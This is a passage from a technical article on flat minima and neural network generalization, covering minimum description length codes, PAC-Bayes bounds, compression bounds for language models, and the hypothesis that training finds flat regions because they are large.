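Besides a large box, they require that every weight change the network's outputs by the same amount when moved to the edge of its interval. More sensitive weights therefore get narrower intervals. They state that, for a given volume, this minimizes the expected description length of the box's centre. Equalizing the weights' effects also helps to make the box large. Suppose two equally sensitive weights may together change an output by 1 unit. Intervals of 0.5 and 0.5 have a product of 0.25, while intervals of 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.09 and take 1.5 more bits to describe.

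The algorithm minimizes the training error plus a multiple of B by gradient descent. This requires second derivatives, but an efficient way of handling them keeps the computation per step comparable to that of ordinary training. In the first test, networks learned from 200 noisy points whether a point's horizontal coordinate was positive. The lowest error rate any classifier could achieve was 9.27%. Ten networks trained the ordinary way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this limit. Ten trained with the algorithm from the same starting weights ended at most 0.25 points above it. The algorithm had switched off every hidden unit but one, the only one the task needs. It also removed an unnecessary unit in a small memory task. In predicting the German stock index from training sets of 24 to 320 examples, it beat ordinary training, weight decay and a pruning method.

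These tests show that the method finds simple networks when simple networks suit the task. They are weaker evidence about flatness, since removing unneeded units could explain the gains by itself, and the networks were tiny by today's standards.

### The agreed prior

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber said their method had an advantage over Hinton and van Camp's because it did not require choosing a good prior over weights. *Flat Minima* (1997), their longer journal article, instead uses a prior over the functions a network can compute. But B still depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer of 1,000 weights by 10 and dividing the next layer, of 100 weights, by 10 leaves the function unchanged. The tolerated intervals scale with the weights, so B falls by 900 × log₂ 10, or about 3,000 bits. A real message would save less than this, or nothing, because the code would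 have to cover larger weights.

Every code for weights depends on a prior. If Alice and Bob agreed on a prior concentrated at her final weights, even a very sharp minimum would take almost no bits to describe. They must therefore choose the prior before seeing the labels or include it in the message. Hinton and van Camp fitted the prior's mean and variance to the data and ignored the bits needed to send them, which is harmless for two numbers. For more flexible priors, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) includes the bits for the prior's parameters in the message length.

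### Sending the labels without the weights

If the weights have a short code and the network fits well, the whole message is short. The message can also be short when the weights have no short code, because Alice does not have to send them. In a *prequential code*, she and Bob agree on a network design, a training program and a random seed. She sends the first few labels uncompressed. Both then train a network on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, which Bob decodes using the same predictions. They retrain on all the labels so far and repeat. At the end, Bob can train on all the data and obtain exactly Alice's network. The length of the message is the total loss of the successive networks on labels they have not yet seen.

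Blier and Ollivier compared this with several codes for the weights, including a *variational code*, the bits-back code with an independent bell curve for each weight. The lengths below are in thousands of bits. For the two codes marked "weights only", encoding the labels would take extra bits.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 199 | 166 |
| 32 bits per weight (weights only) | 8,600 | 428,000 |
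| Compressed network (weights only) | 400 | 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The variational code compresses real labels. On random labels, it ended up as long as the uncompressed labels, and the weights held no information. Variational training minimizes exactly this code length, yet the code is about twice as long as the prequential code on CIFAR-10 and five times as long on MNIST. Its best networks were also small and not very accurate. They scored under 67% on the CIFAR-10 test set, while the best prequential network scored 93%.

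Blier and Ollivier did not determine the cause. The optimization may have been poor, independent bell curves may fit the true posterior badly, or the exact Bayesian code may itself be long. They thought the choice of prior was unlikely to be the cause, because changing it made little difference.

If the independent bell curves are the cause, the regions around trained networks are larger than the variational code suggests. For example, a valley might run diagonally across two weights, with a curvature of 100 across it and 0.01 along it. The curvature along each weight's axis is then about 50, so independent bell curves cover about a fiftieth of the valley and use 5.6 more bits than necessary for the two weights. Boxes with edges parallel to the weight axes have the same problem.

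The success of the prequential code, however, does not support the case for flat minima. The code's length depends on how well the training program generalizes at each stage, not on the curvature around the final weights. Using it to explain generalization would also be circular, because the code is short when the networks predict unseen labels well. Like the Bayesian evidence, it also counts early prediction errors in full. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted better than uniform guessing after 1,000 examples, but the total message became shorter than the plain one only after 5,000.

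### Reading the weights' cost from the learning curve

Blier and Ollivier suggested measuring the information in the weights by taking the prequential length and subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final network. The difference, called the *regret*, is the area between the learning curve and the final loss on a plot of loss against examples seen. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) therefore treats a model as simple if training can find it from few examples. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) regard the area as a useful heuristic and offer a more rigorous estimate, which sums the KL divergences between a teacher network and a student network.

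Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved the heuristic in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They showed that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the weights. Their code assigns short messages to the weights that the training program tends to produce when the labels vary. This corresponds to a very different prior from a Gaussian, and the theorem does not imply that networks with short codes lie at flat minima.

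Yang and colleagues also found correlations above 0.9 between regret and the generalization gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is partly expected, because regret is itself a kind of generalization gap, summed over smaller training sets. It compares the loss on each block before and after training on that block.

### Volume and the compression of language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, return to the two-part code and base its lengths directly on volume. Alice and Bob share a finite list of distributions, chosen so that everything the network can express lies within a KL divergence of ε from some entry. An entry's code length is

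log(total volume of weight space / volume of weights within ε of the entry),

so entries that fill more of weight space take fewer bits. A smaller ε gives a better fit but a longer code, and the best choice shrinks as 1/N. If the examples are independent and the network can represent the true distribution, the message exceeds the ideal one by about λ log N nats. Here λ without an index is the learning coefficient, the exponent at which the volume shrinks with the threshold.

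If all n curvatures are positive, λ is n/2, and the size of the curvatures affects only terms that do not grow with N. Degenerate directions, where the curvature is zero, can make λ much smaller. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, the leading term is 7.8 million bits if λ is n/2, and 15,600 bits if λ is 1,000. With enough data, directions of zero curvature save far more bits than directions of low but positive curvature.

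Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. At different points in training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of levels needed with an estimate of λ. The two rose together, and a linear fit gave an R² of 0.98 or better over selected stretches of training. The relationship was weaker when they compressed the weight matrices by factorization, and pruning gave curves too irregular to compare.

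The fit supports the theory less than the R² suggests. Both quantities grow during training, so a correlation between them is easy to get. The theory also predicts that λ is proportional to the bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the straight line is for the number of levels itself. The estimates of λ are only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. For the largest model, they would imply less than a millionth of a bit per weight at this threshold, but even rounding every weight to one of two values takes one bit per weight. The experiment therefore does not confirm the formula, though the mismatch does not refute it, because the formula holds only for small thresholds and omits constants.

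The models also became harder to compress as they learned to predict text better. A two-part code allows for this, because a better fit can shorten the encoded data by more than it lengthens the description of the weights. Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.01 nats per example lower than another but a learning coefficient 100 higher. With 10,000 examples, the lower-loss minimum saves 100 nats on the data but needs 921 more to describe the weights, so the simpler minimum gives the shorter message. With a million examples, the lower-loss minimum gives the shorter message, because it saves 10,000 nats on the data and needs only 1,382 more for the weights.

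## PAC-Bayes guarantees for networks with perturbed weights

High evidence and a short description are both reasons to trust a network, but a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives a numerical upper limit on its expected test error. The bound combines the training error with the KL divergence of the distribution over weights from a prior, and it holds with high probability even if the prior was a poor guess. It applies to networks with random noise in their weights, and at a flat minimum this noise raises the training error only slightly.

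### The theorem

Choose a distribution P over weights before seeing the training data. Then look at the data, train in any way you like, and choose a second distribution Q. Instead of using one fixed network, draw new weights from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

Here P is the prior and Q the posterior, though Q need not come from Bayes' rule. ê(Q) is the average fraction of the N training examples that networks drawn from Q get wrong, and e(Q) is the same average for new examples. The training examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones. δ is the chance of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

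If Q equals P, the data have not influenced the weights, and the penalty is only 0.009 for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Moving Q away from P to fit the data increases the penalty. In the bits-back code, KL(Q‖P) is the net message length for sending the weights, so the penalty is small when the weights take few bits per training example. The penalty reaches 1 when the divergence is about 2N nats. Since no error rate exceeds 1, a bound of 1 or more is *vacuous*. Raising the confidence level has little effect, because lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds only 11 nats.

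The square-root form follows from a stronger one, which Maurer (2004) proves in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* for N ≥ 8:

kl(ê(Q)‖e(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√N/δ)) / N.

The lower-case kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)) is the KL divergence between coin flips with heads probabilities q and p. It is at least 2(q−p)², which gives the square-root form of the bound. The stronger form helps most when the training error is near zero. If the training error is zero and the right-hand side is 0.05, the square-root form limits the test error to 0.16, while the stronger form limits it to 0.049.

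### Why it holds

If a single network θ is fixed before anyone sees the data, its training error ê(θ) is an average over N independent examples, so it is rarely far from the true error e(θ). Maurer makes this precise by proving that the average of exp(N·kl(ê(θ)‖e(θ))) over all possible training sets is at most 2√N.

A trained network was not fixed in advance, though. Training selected it because it did well on these particular examples. With finitely many candidates, one could add up their chances of failing, but weight space contains infinitely many. As the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, PAC-Bayes proofs replace this sum with the *change-of-measure inequality*. For any function φ of the weights and any Q,

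E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp φ],

where E_Q and E_P are averages over draws from Q and P. The proof takes one line. The difference E_Q[φ] − KL(Q‖P) equals E_Q[log(exp(φ)·P/Q)], and since the logarithm is concave, this is at most log E_Q[exp(φ)·P/Q], which is log E_P[exp φ].

Now set φ(θ) = N·kl(ê(θ)‖e(θ)). Because P does not depend on the data, one can average exp φ over training sets first and over networks second, so the mean of E_P[exp φ] over training sets is again at most 2√N. By Markov's inequality, E_P[exp φ] is at most 2√N/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term is then at most log(2√N/δ), and this holds for every Q at once because the term does not depend on Q. Since kl is convex, N·kl(ê(Q)‖e(Q)) is at most E_Q[φ], and dividing by N completes the proof.

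The bound holds even if the true weights were not drawn from P. A bad prior makes the KL divergence large, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

### Gaussian noise around a minimum

Let θ be the trained weights and θ₀ a point fixed before training, such as the random starting weights. Take Q to be θ plus independent Gaussian noise of width σ in every weight, and P to be θ₀ plus noise of the same width. Then

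KL(Q‖P) = ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2σ².

More noise reduces the penalty by making the two distributions overlap more, but it also raises the training loss. A displacement t along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian adds ½λᵢt² to the loss, which averages ½λᵢσ². Over all directions, the loss rises by about ½σ²·tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. At a flat minimum, σ can therefore be larger for the same rise in loss, which gives a smaller bound.

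Suppose there are 60,000 training examples and the squared distance ‖θ − θ₀‖² is 100. With σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 nats and the penalty about 0.20. With σ = 0.05, the divergence is 20,000 nats and the penalty about 0.41. To add the effect on the training data, one has to convert loss into errors. A wrong prediction gives the correct label a probability of at most ½ and so has a loss of at least log 2, which means that the error rate is at most the loss divided by log 2. For a minimum with zero loss, the bounds are then:

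| Noise width σ | Penalty | Bound if tr(H) = 10 | Bound if tr(H) = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The best width is about 0.11 for the flatter minimum, which gives a bound of 0.27, and about 0.05 for the sharper one, which gives 0.59. In general, ignoring the small logarithmic term, the best bound grows as the cube root of ‖θ − θ₀‖²·tr(H)/N. Choosing σ after training would make P depend on the data, but listing a thousand widths in advance and giving each a thousandth of δ easily fixes this and adds 6.9 nats.

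The bound is only an upper limit, so a large value at a sharp minimum is not evidence of a large test error. For example, the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used can raise some curvatures a hundredfold, and so make the guarantee vacuous, without changing any predictions.

### Why sharpness needs a norm beside it

The distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ matters as much as the trace. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) split the bound into the *expected sharpness*, the average rise in training loss under the noise, and the KL term. With a prior centred on zero, the KL term is ‖θ‖²/2σ², so they argue that sharpness can limit a network's capacity only together with the size of its weights.

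A classifier can become flatter just by becoming more confident. Suppose a two-class network trained with logistic loss already fits its training data, and the weights of its last layer are doubled. The score of a correctly classified example might rise from 5 to 10, where the loss has almost levelled off. The curvature of that example's loss in the last layer's weights then falls by a factor of nearly 150, but no prediction changes. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that arbitrarily flat solutions can fit the training data under logistic loss, and that flatness alone does not ensure generalization. The norm of the weights reflects their growth, which the curvature does not show.

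Combining the two also limits what rescaling can do. Suppose the two layers of a ReLU network contribute T₁ and T₂ to the trace and have norms r₁ and r₂. Multiplying the first layer by a and dividing the second by a changes the product of trace and squared norm to

(T₁/a² + T₂a²)(r₁²a² + r₂²/a²).

Rescaling can increase this quantity without limit and so make the guarantee useless. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, however, the quantity never falls below (√T₁·r₁ + √T₂·r₂)², which limits how much rescaling can improve the guarantee.

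Neyshabur and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers trained on parts of CIFAR-10, with true or random labels. Among the smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels, so ranking by sharpness alone put them in the wrong order. When they varied the noise and plotted expected sharpness against KL divergence, the curves for true labels were clearly lower. They also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images together with a varying number of randomly labelled ones, much like the poisoned networks described earlier. All the networks fitted the correct labels perfectly, but test error increased with the number of random labels. Sharpness again predicted test error poorly, but at a fixed expected sharpness, the networks with higher test error had larger norms.

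The combined measure failed a third test. As the researchers widened a two-layer network for MNIST, test error kept falling, but the measure stopped falling at about 128 hidden units.

Jiang and colleagues later studied more than 10,000 networks, also with discouraging results. Two measures that combine sharpness and norm had rank correlations of only 0.360 and 0.398 with the generalization gap, and dropping the norm made little difference. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that combining the two quantities caused the poor results. They kept them separate and counted how often a network that was lower on both had a larger gap. With suitable measures, the pair explained the gaps well in most settings, though not all. The size of the perturbation mattered most, and sharpness measured over larger perturbations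 often worked where the curvature at the minimum failed. The theorem suggests this should happen, because the noise in a useful bound has a definite width, and the Hessian describes the noise's effect only if the loss stays quadratic that far from the minimum.

### The first useful bound for a large network

Older guarantees depend on the network's design but not on the weights found by training. For a fully connected network on MNIST, they become vacuous with as few as 72 hidden units in the first layer. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) searched directly for the best Q and obtained bounds well below 1 for networks with up to 2.4 million weights.

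They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. After ordinary training with SGD, they gave each weight its own noise width and ran another 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the PAC-Bayes bound, adjusting the weights, the noise widths and the width of the prior together. They centred the prior on the random starting weights instead of on zero, which shortens the distance in the KL term. For the final figure they used the stronger form of the theorem. Three of their seven experiments show the pattern:

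| | 600 hidden units, true labels | Two layers of 1,200, true labels | 600 hidden units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error after SGD | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.508 |
| Test error with noise | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.503 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.161 | 0.223 | 1.352 |

Across six designs trained on true labels, the bounds ranged from 0.161 to 0.223. The square-root form would have given about 0.24 in place of the smallest. A fivefold increase in the number of weights raised the bound by less than half. On random labels the bound was vacuous, although a valid bound could have been as low as about 0.5. Dziugaite and Roy note that the search would ideally have ended with a training error of nearly 50% and a KL term of almost zero. Instead, it ended with a training error of about 11% and a very large KL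 term.

The bounds are still about five or six times the actual error of the noisy networks, and testing on held-out images gives a far tighter estimate with far less work. The bounds are valuable as an explanation, because they prove that a good part of the networks' success follows from a wide region of low error not too far from the initial weights, which can be measured on the training data.

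These guarantees apply to the noisy network, not to the one that SGD produced. Dziugaite and Roy found that SGD's weights stayed close to the centre of Q relative to the noise widths, but a particular network near the centre could still be worse than the average. If the average error is at most 0.161, up to a third of the draws could have an error of 0.48. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) obtains a bound for a single network by adding a limit on how far the noise can move the outputs. If the network classifies its training examples by a wide enough margin that the noise can't overturn those predictions, the guarantee also holds for the network without noise. The resulting bound depends on the norms of the layers.

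### Noise that follows the curvature

Equal noise in every direction is wasteful, because the steepest directions restrict the noise everywhere. Suppose instead that the noise has variance sᵢ along the i-th eigenvector, while the prior has variance τ² in all directions. The training loss rises by ½ Σᵢ λᵢsᵢ, and the divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ‖θ − θ₀‖²/2τ² + ½ Σᵢ [sᵢ/τ² − 1 + log(τ²/sᵢ)].

To find the best variances, it is easier to drop the square root and minimize the expected training loss plus KL(Q‖P)/β, for some constant β. Bounds of this shape result from applying the change-of-measure inequality to β times the gap between test and training loss, as *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) does. The sum splits into one problem per direction, with the solution sᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + 1/τ²). Substituting it leaves

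L(θ) + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/2βτ² + (1/2β) Σᵢ log(1 + βτ²λᵢ).

The logarithm of the determinant of I + βτ²H now replaces the trace. With τ = 0.1 and β = 60,000, a direction with curvature 100 gets noise of width 0.0004 and adds 5.5 nats to the sum of ½ log(1 + βτ²λᵢ). A direction with curvature 0.01 gets noise of width 0.04 and adds 1 nat, while a direction with no curvature keeps the full width of the prior and adds nothing. The ten-thousandfold increase in curvature from 0.01 to 100 therefore raises the penalty less than sixfold.

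If β is the number of training examples, τ² is 1/α and the prior is centred on zero, this expression multiplied by −N equals the Laplace approximation to the log evidence. The Bayesian and PAC-Bayes arguments then give the same ranking of minima, but the PAC-Bayes argument does not require the prior to be true.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, derives the same formula and calls flatness an information penalty. Most of the paper is about training itself. Picture the current weights as the centre of a bell curve with fixed covariance Σ. A step of SGD moves this centre just as a Bayesian update would if the loss were linear. For a gradient g, a learning rate η and any reference point u, the step satisfies

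η⟨g, θ − u⟩ = I_before(u) − I_after(u) + ½η²gᵀΣg,

where I(u) is the KL divergence between bell curves centred on u and on the weights. The equation is exact, and Balsubramani notes that the algebra is classical; the interpretation is new. It does not prove that a network generalizes, which still takes a PAC-Bayes bound, and it does not explain why SGD would keep the information in the weights small.

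The paper also warns that such bounds can be vacuous. Balsubramani computes the bound for a prior of equal width in all directions and noise with variance proportional to 1/λᵢ. For a network with 1.47 million weights and 50,000 training images, the bound falls below 1 only if the arithmetic mean of the values 1/λᵢ is less than 1.15 times their geometric mean, so the curvatures would have to be almost equal. In a trained image classifier, the largest eigenvalues alone ranged from 0.3 to 81, and some others were negative, and the formula does not apply to negative eigenvalues.

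This result applies only to noise with variance proportional to 1/λᵢ. In nearly flat directions, such noise becomes far wider than the prior, which also increases the KL divergence. The variances sᵢ derived above never exceed τ², so flat directions add nothing to the divergence. Dziugaite and Roy also used a prior with the same width in every direction, and their bounds were not vacuous.

Balsubramani's measurements are a better reason for caution, because they show how little one can infer from the sharpness term alone. Image classifiers trained with batches of 8,192 ended at sharper minima and had wider gaps between training and test performance than those trained with batches of 128, as the flatness argument predicts. But the relation reversed across optimizers, where Lion ended at the flattest minima and had the widest gap. This reversal does not contradict the theorem, because Balsubramani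 measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue, which differs from the log determinant and changes under rescaling.

### Guarantees for language models

Bounds for large language models mostly use codes instead of Gaussian noise. They assign every possible network a code word in advance and give the network a prior probability of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its code word in bits. If Q puts all its probability on one network, KL(Q‖P) is the length of that network's code word in nats. The guarantee then covers a single network with no noise in its weights, but that network must be the compressed one.

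Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous results of this kind in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They trained GPT-2 models with few adjustable parameters by restricting the weight changes to low-rank matrices within a random subspace. They kept the loss bounded by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess. For sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), their best bound on the loss was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. Their best bound on how often the model's top choice is wrong was 96.17%. These bounds are barely better than chance, and the compression needed to reach them makes the model much worse.

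Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, avoided most of this damage by counting tokens instead of documents, which gives far more data per weight. Their models had about one weight for every 20 training tokens, roughly the best balance for a given computing budget. At 3 bits per weight, the description takes only about a tenth of a nat per token. In their worked example, the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token:

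- 1.2 for the length of the description
- 0.5 for keeping the loss bounded
- 0.1 for the errors from rounding the weights
- 0.03 for the variation in the loss

The training loss is around 2 nats per token, and a bound of about 11 or more is vacuous. For Pythia models rounded to 4 bits per weight, the bounds improved with model size, because rounding degraded larger models less and their losses varied less.

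Flatness still matters because the harm from rounding the weights depends on the Hessian. Finzi and colleagues argue that larger models tolerate rounding better if most of their curvatures are small. They found mostly small curvatures in practice but could not explain why. Their guarantee concerns how well a model would predict if each next token in the training text were redrawn with the preceding text unchanged, so it does not cover entirely new documents.

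The same approach extends to later stages of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats the pretrained model as known in advance and encodes only the change that reinforcement learning makes to its weights.

The tightest bounds for models with billions of weights come from a code that encodes the choice of training examples instead of rounding the weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) modifies the prequential code, in which the receiver repeats the training run on transmitted data. A student model generates candidate training examples from a random seed shared by the sender and receiver. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one of them, and the sender transmits only its position in the list. This takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's,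 which is very few when the two nearly agree. The receiver can then train an identical student without access to the teacher or the real data.

For language models with a compute-optimal balance of weights and data, the code needs about 1 bit per weight. The resulting guarantees are better than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does not hurt performance. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had much shorter codes. The code's length depends on how much the student still has to learn from the teacher at each step, not on the curvature where training ends, so the best current guarantees for language models do not rely on flat minima.

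## The claim that flat regions are found because they are large

The Bayesian, description-length and PAC-Bayes arguments give reasons to expect a network at a flat minimum to generalize. They do not explain why training would end there when many other weight settings fit the data just as well. The volume hypothesis is that flat regions are so large that a search through weight space is likely to end in one.

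### The argument in steps

In full strength, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many weight settings fit the training data, including some that generalize badly.
2. The settings that generalize well fill far more of weight space than those that do not.
3. Training lands in regions that fit the data roughly in proportion to their volume.
4. Training therefore nearly always produces a network that generalizes, and the optimizer needs no special virtue.

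The conclusion opposes a common view that gradient descent is inherently biased toward good solutions. Madhow and Wang ask whether optimizers "need to be secret geniuses". In *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on their 2023 paper, Chiang, Ni and colleagues answer that volume alone lets networks generalize when data are scarce, based on experiments with at most 32 training images.

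Either premise could be false on its own. The volume that good solutions fill would not matter if volume had no effect on which solutions training finds. If training did favor larger volumes but bad solutions filled more of the space, it would find bad networks.

### Bad solutions on purpose

The evidence for the first premise comes from poisoned networks. Wu and colleagues made theirs by adding "attack" data with wrong labels and minimizing

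L_train(θ) + γ·L_attack(θ).

A larger γ or a larger attack set makes the network worse on the test set. For their small networks, Wu and colleagues kept the correct labels on only the first 512 training images and used all the others for the attack.

Huang and colleagues made their poisoned networks in much the same way. In one test, they trained a network with SGD on the swiss roll, a two-class problem with points arranged in a spiral. They saved the weights after every tenth pass through the data and started a poisoned training run from each saved set. Every poisoned run found a network that fitted the training points almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing scores 50%. The ordinary run ended at 98.5%. They conclude that bad minima lie close to the whole path of SGD. They illustrate this closeness with a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, but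 the runs show that bad solutions exist and are easy to reach with the wrong objective.

Having many weights does not by itself favour solutions that generalize. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 convolutional network with 269,722 weights on CIFAR-10. They also trained a linear model with 298,369 weights, using pixel values and products of pairs of pixels as inputs. Both fitted the training images, but the network scored 92% on the test set and the linear model 49%. Wu and colleagues argue that flatness cannot help a linear model with squared loss, because its Hessian depends on the inputs and not on the weights, so all its solutions are equally flat.

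### Changing the optimizer and the starting point

If the shape of the loss surface is responsible, other optimizers should do about as well as SGD. Wu and colleagues first tested this by removing the noise that comes from random batches. They trained three small networks on 10,000 MNIST images, once with batches of 128 and once with the full training set at every step. LeNet, an early convolutional network, scored 97.87% with small batches and 97.85% with the full batch. The other two networks scored 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points higher with small batches.

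They also varied the distribution of the starting weights. Across four distributions, with six runs each, average test accuracy ranged from 98.99% to 99.19% for LeNet on MNIST, and from 79.06% to 84.56% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues trained a third design, VGG13, with eleven gradient methods and two other methods, and all thirteen produced networks that generalized far better than the linear model.

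A difference of five points on CIFAR-10 would matter a great deal to anyone building a classifier, but Wu and colleagues set such differences aside because they want to explain the gap between ordinary networks and those that do no better than guessing. Their evidence that batch noise does not explain this gap is good. It does not rule out gradient descent itself, since full-batch training still follows the gradient downhill from a random start. Ruling that out requires a method such as guess and check, which never updates the weights.

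### How large the gap is

To compare volumes, Wu and colleagues added up the logarithms of the k largest eigenvalues of the Hessian,

V(k) = log λ₁ + … + log λ_k.

An increase of 2 in V(k) shrinks the volume of a low-loss region by a factor of e, according to the volume formula, if the other curvatures stay the same. The experiments used dozens of networks with 3,781 weights, trained on MNIST and on house numbers. The poisoned networks had much larger leading eigenvalues, and V(k) rose as test accuracy fell. Among networks with about the same accuracy, however, V(k) was almost no help in identifying the better ones. It also omits most directions, because most eigenvalues were close to zero and some were negative.

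Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much compute for a ResNet-32 with about half a million weights, so they estimated its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Poisoned networks were again sharper by this measure. But a few large curvatures dominate the norm, so, like the trace, it can be a misleading measure of volume.

Wu and colleagues also proved a result for two-layer networks. Let B be the first-layer weights, and let I_c be a matrix that, once the network fits its data, is close to the Hessian for the first layer's biases, up to a constant. Then

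2·E‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖B‖⁴ + ‖I_c‖².

The left side measures how fast the network's output f changes with its input x, so a rapidly varying function needs large weights or high curvature. Complicated functions with small weights must therefore be sharp, but simple functions can be sharp too. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make any function sharp in this sense. The inequality therefore does not imply Wu and colleagues' conclusion that simple functions lie in flat regions.

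Huang and colleagues estimated the volume of the region around each minimum by measuring how far they could move in 3,000 random directions before the loss reached 0.1. They varied the amount of poison to get networks with a range of test accuracies, and the networks with lower accuracy had smaller regions. On the house-number data, the regions around good minima were larger than those around bad minima by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude.

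That number is less extreme than it looks. In a space of 270,000 dimensions, a region only 9% wider in every direction has 10^10,000 times the volume, so a small systematic error in the measured widths could change the result by thousands of orders of magnitude.

Other groups have reproduced the direction of the effect. Fan and colleagues found smaller regions for poisoned networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, usually even when poisoned examples made up only about 3% of the training set. Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, using regions defined by the networks' predictions on test images. The poisoned network ended with the smaller region, but it had the larger one for much of training. Its region became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps, around the time it began to overfit.

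Huang and colleagues use margins to explain why flat minima should avoid bad predictions. Moving the weights a little shifts the boundary between two classes slightly. If the boundary is far from the training points, no predicted labels change and the loss stays low. Their poisoned swiss-roll network had boundaries that wound tightly around individual points, so a slight shift misclassified them.

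They tested this explanation on a problem in which the sensible solution is sharp. They arranged two classes in rings, so that a circle separates them. With a wide gap between the rings, training consistently found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, two networks with different random starts instead learned irregular boundaries that isolated points of the rarer class and stayed far from those of the other. The volume argument predicts this result, but a narrow gap also requires an output that changes abruptly, which gradient descent might learn slowly for reasons unrelated to volume.

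### Fair between regions, unfair within them

None of these measurements shows that training finds flat regions because they are large. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of this premise. The strongest is that training draws its final weights from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks and use it mainly as a starting point. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy variant of SGD, would eventually sample from the posterior, but only after an unrealistically long time.

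They use a quadratic loss to show that ordinary training shrinks the spread of weights in steep directions, relative to flat ones, far more than Bayesian inference would. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 4, and the starting weights are equally spread in both directions. Gradient descent with tiny steps multiplies the spread along each direction by exp(−λᵢt) after time t, where λᵢ is the curvature. At t = 1 the remaining spreads are 37% and 1.8% of the original, a ratio of about 20, and by t = 2 the ratio is about 400. In a posterior dominated by the data, the ratio would be 2. Noise of equal strength in all directions would correct this mismatch, but SGD's noise is uneven.

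Scherlis and Belrose therefore restrict the hypothesis to comparisons between regions. The probability that training ends in a low-loss region should be proportional to the region's volume under the prior, even if the final weights are spread unevenly inside it. This version assumes a link between the size of a low-loss region and the number of starting points that lead to it, which the argument of Huang and colleagues lacked. The assumption would fail if a large share of starting points led to a small low-loss region.

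They also give a weaker version that allows the optimizer preferences of its own. Let A and B be two regions with equally low training loss, such as one that generalizes and one that does not. If μ is volume under the prior and d is the probability of ending in a region divided by its volume, then

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ(A)/μ(B)] + log [d(A)/d(B)].

This equation is always true. The hypothesis is that the volume term remains larger than the density term even at the end of training. For example, if A has 10^10,000 times the volume of B, but training is 10^9,000 times more likely to end in B per unit of volume, the odds are still 10^1,000 to one that training ends in A rather than B. Volume alone would predict the right region but overstate the odds by 9,000 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose measured volumes but not the density term, so their experiments are compatible with this version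 of the claim but don't test it.

The hypothesis that flat regions are found because they are large could also explain why Adam and similar optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, often generalize worse than SGD. Simple functions take up more of weight space than complicated ones, and these optimizers may partly cancel that advantage by moving more evenly through the space of functions. If this is right, the choice of optimizer matters because it can weaken the effect of volume.

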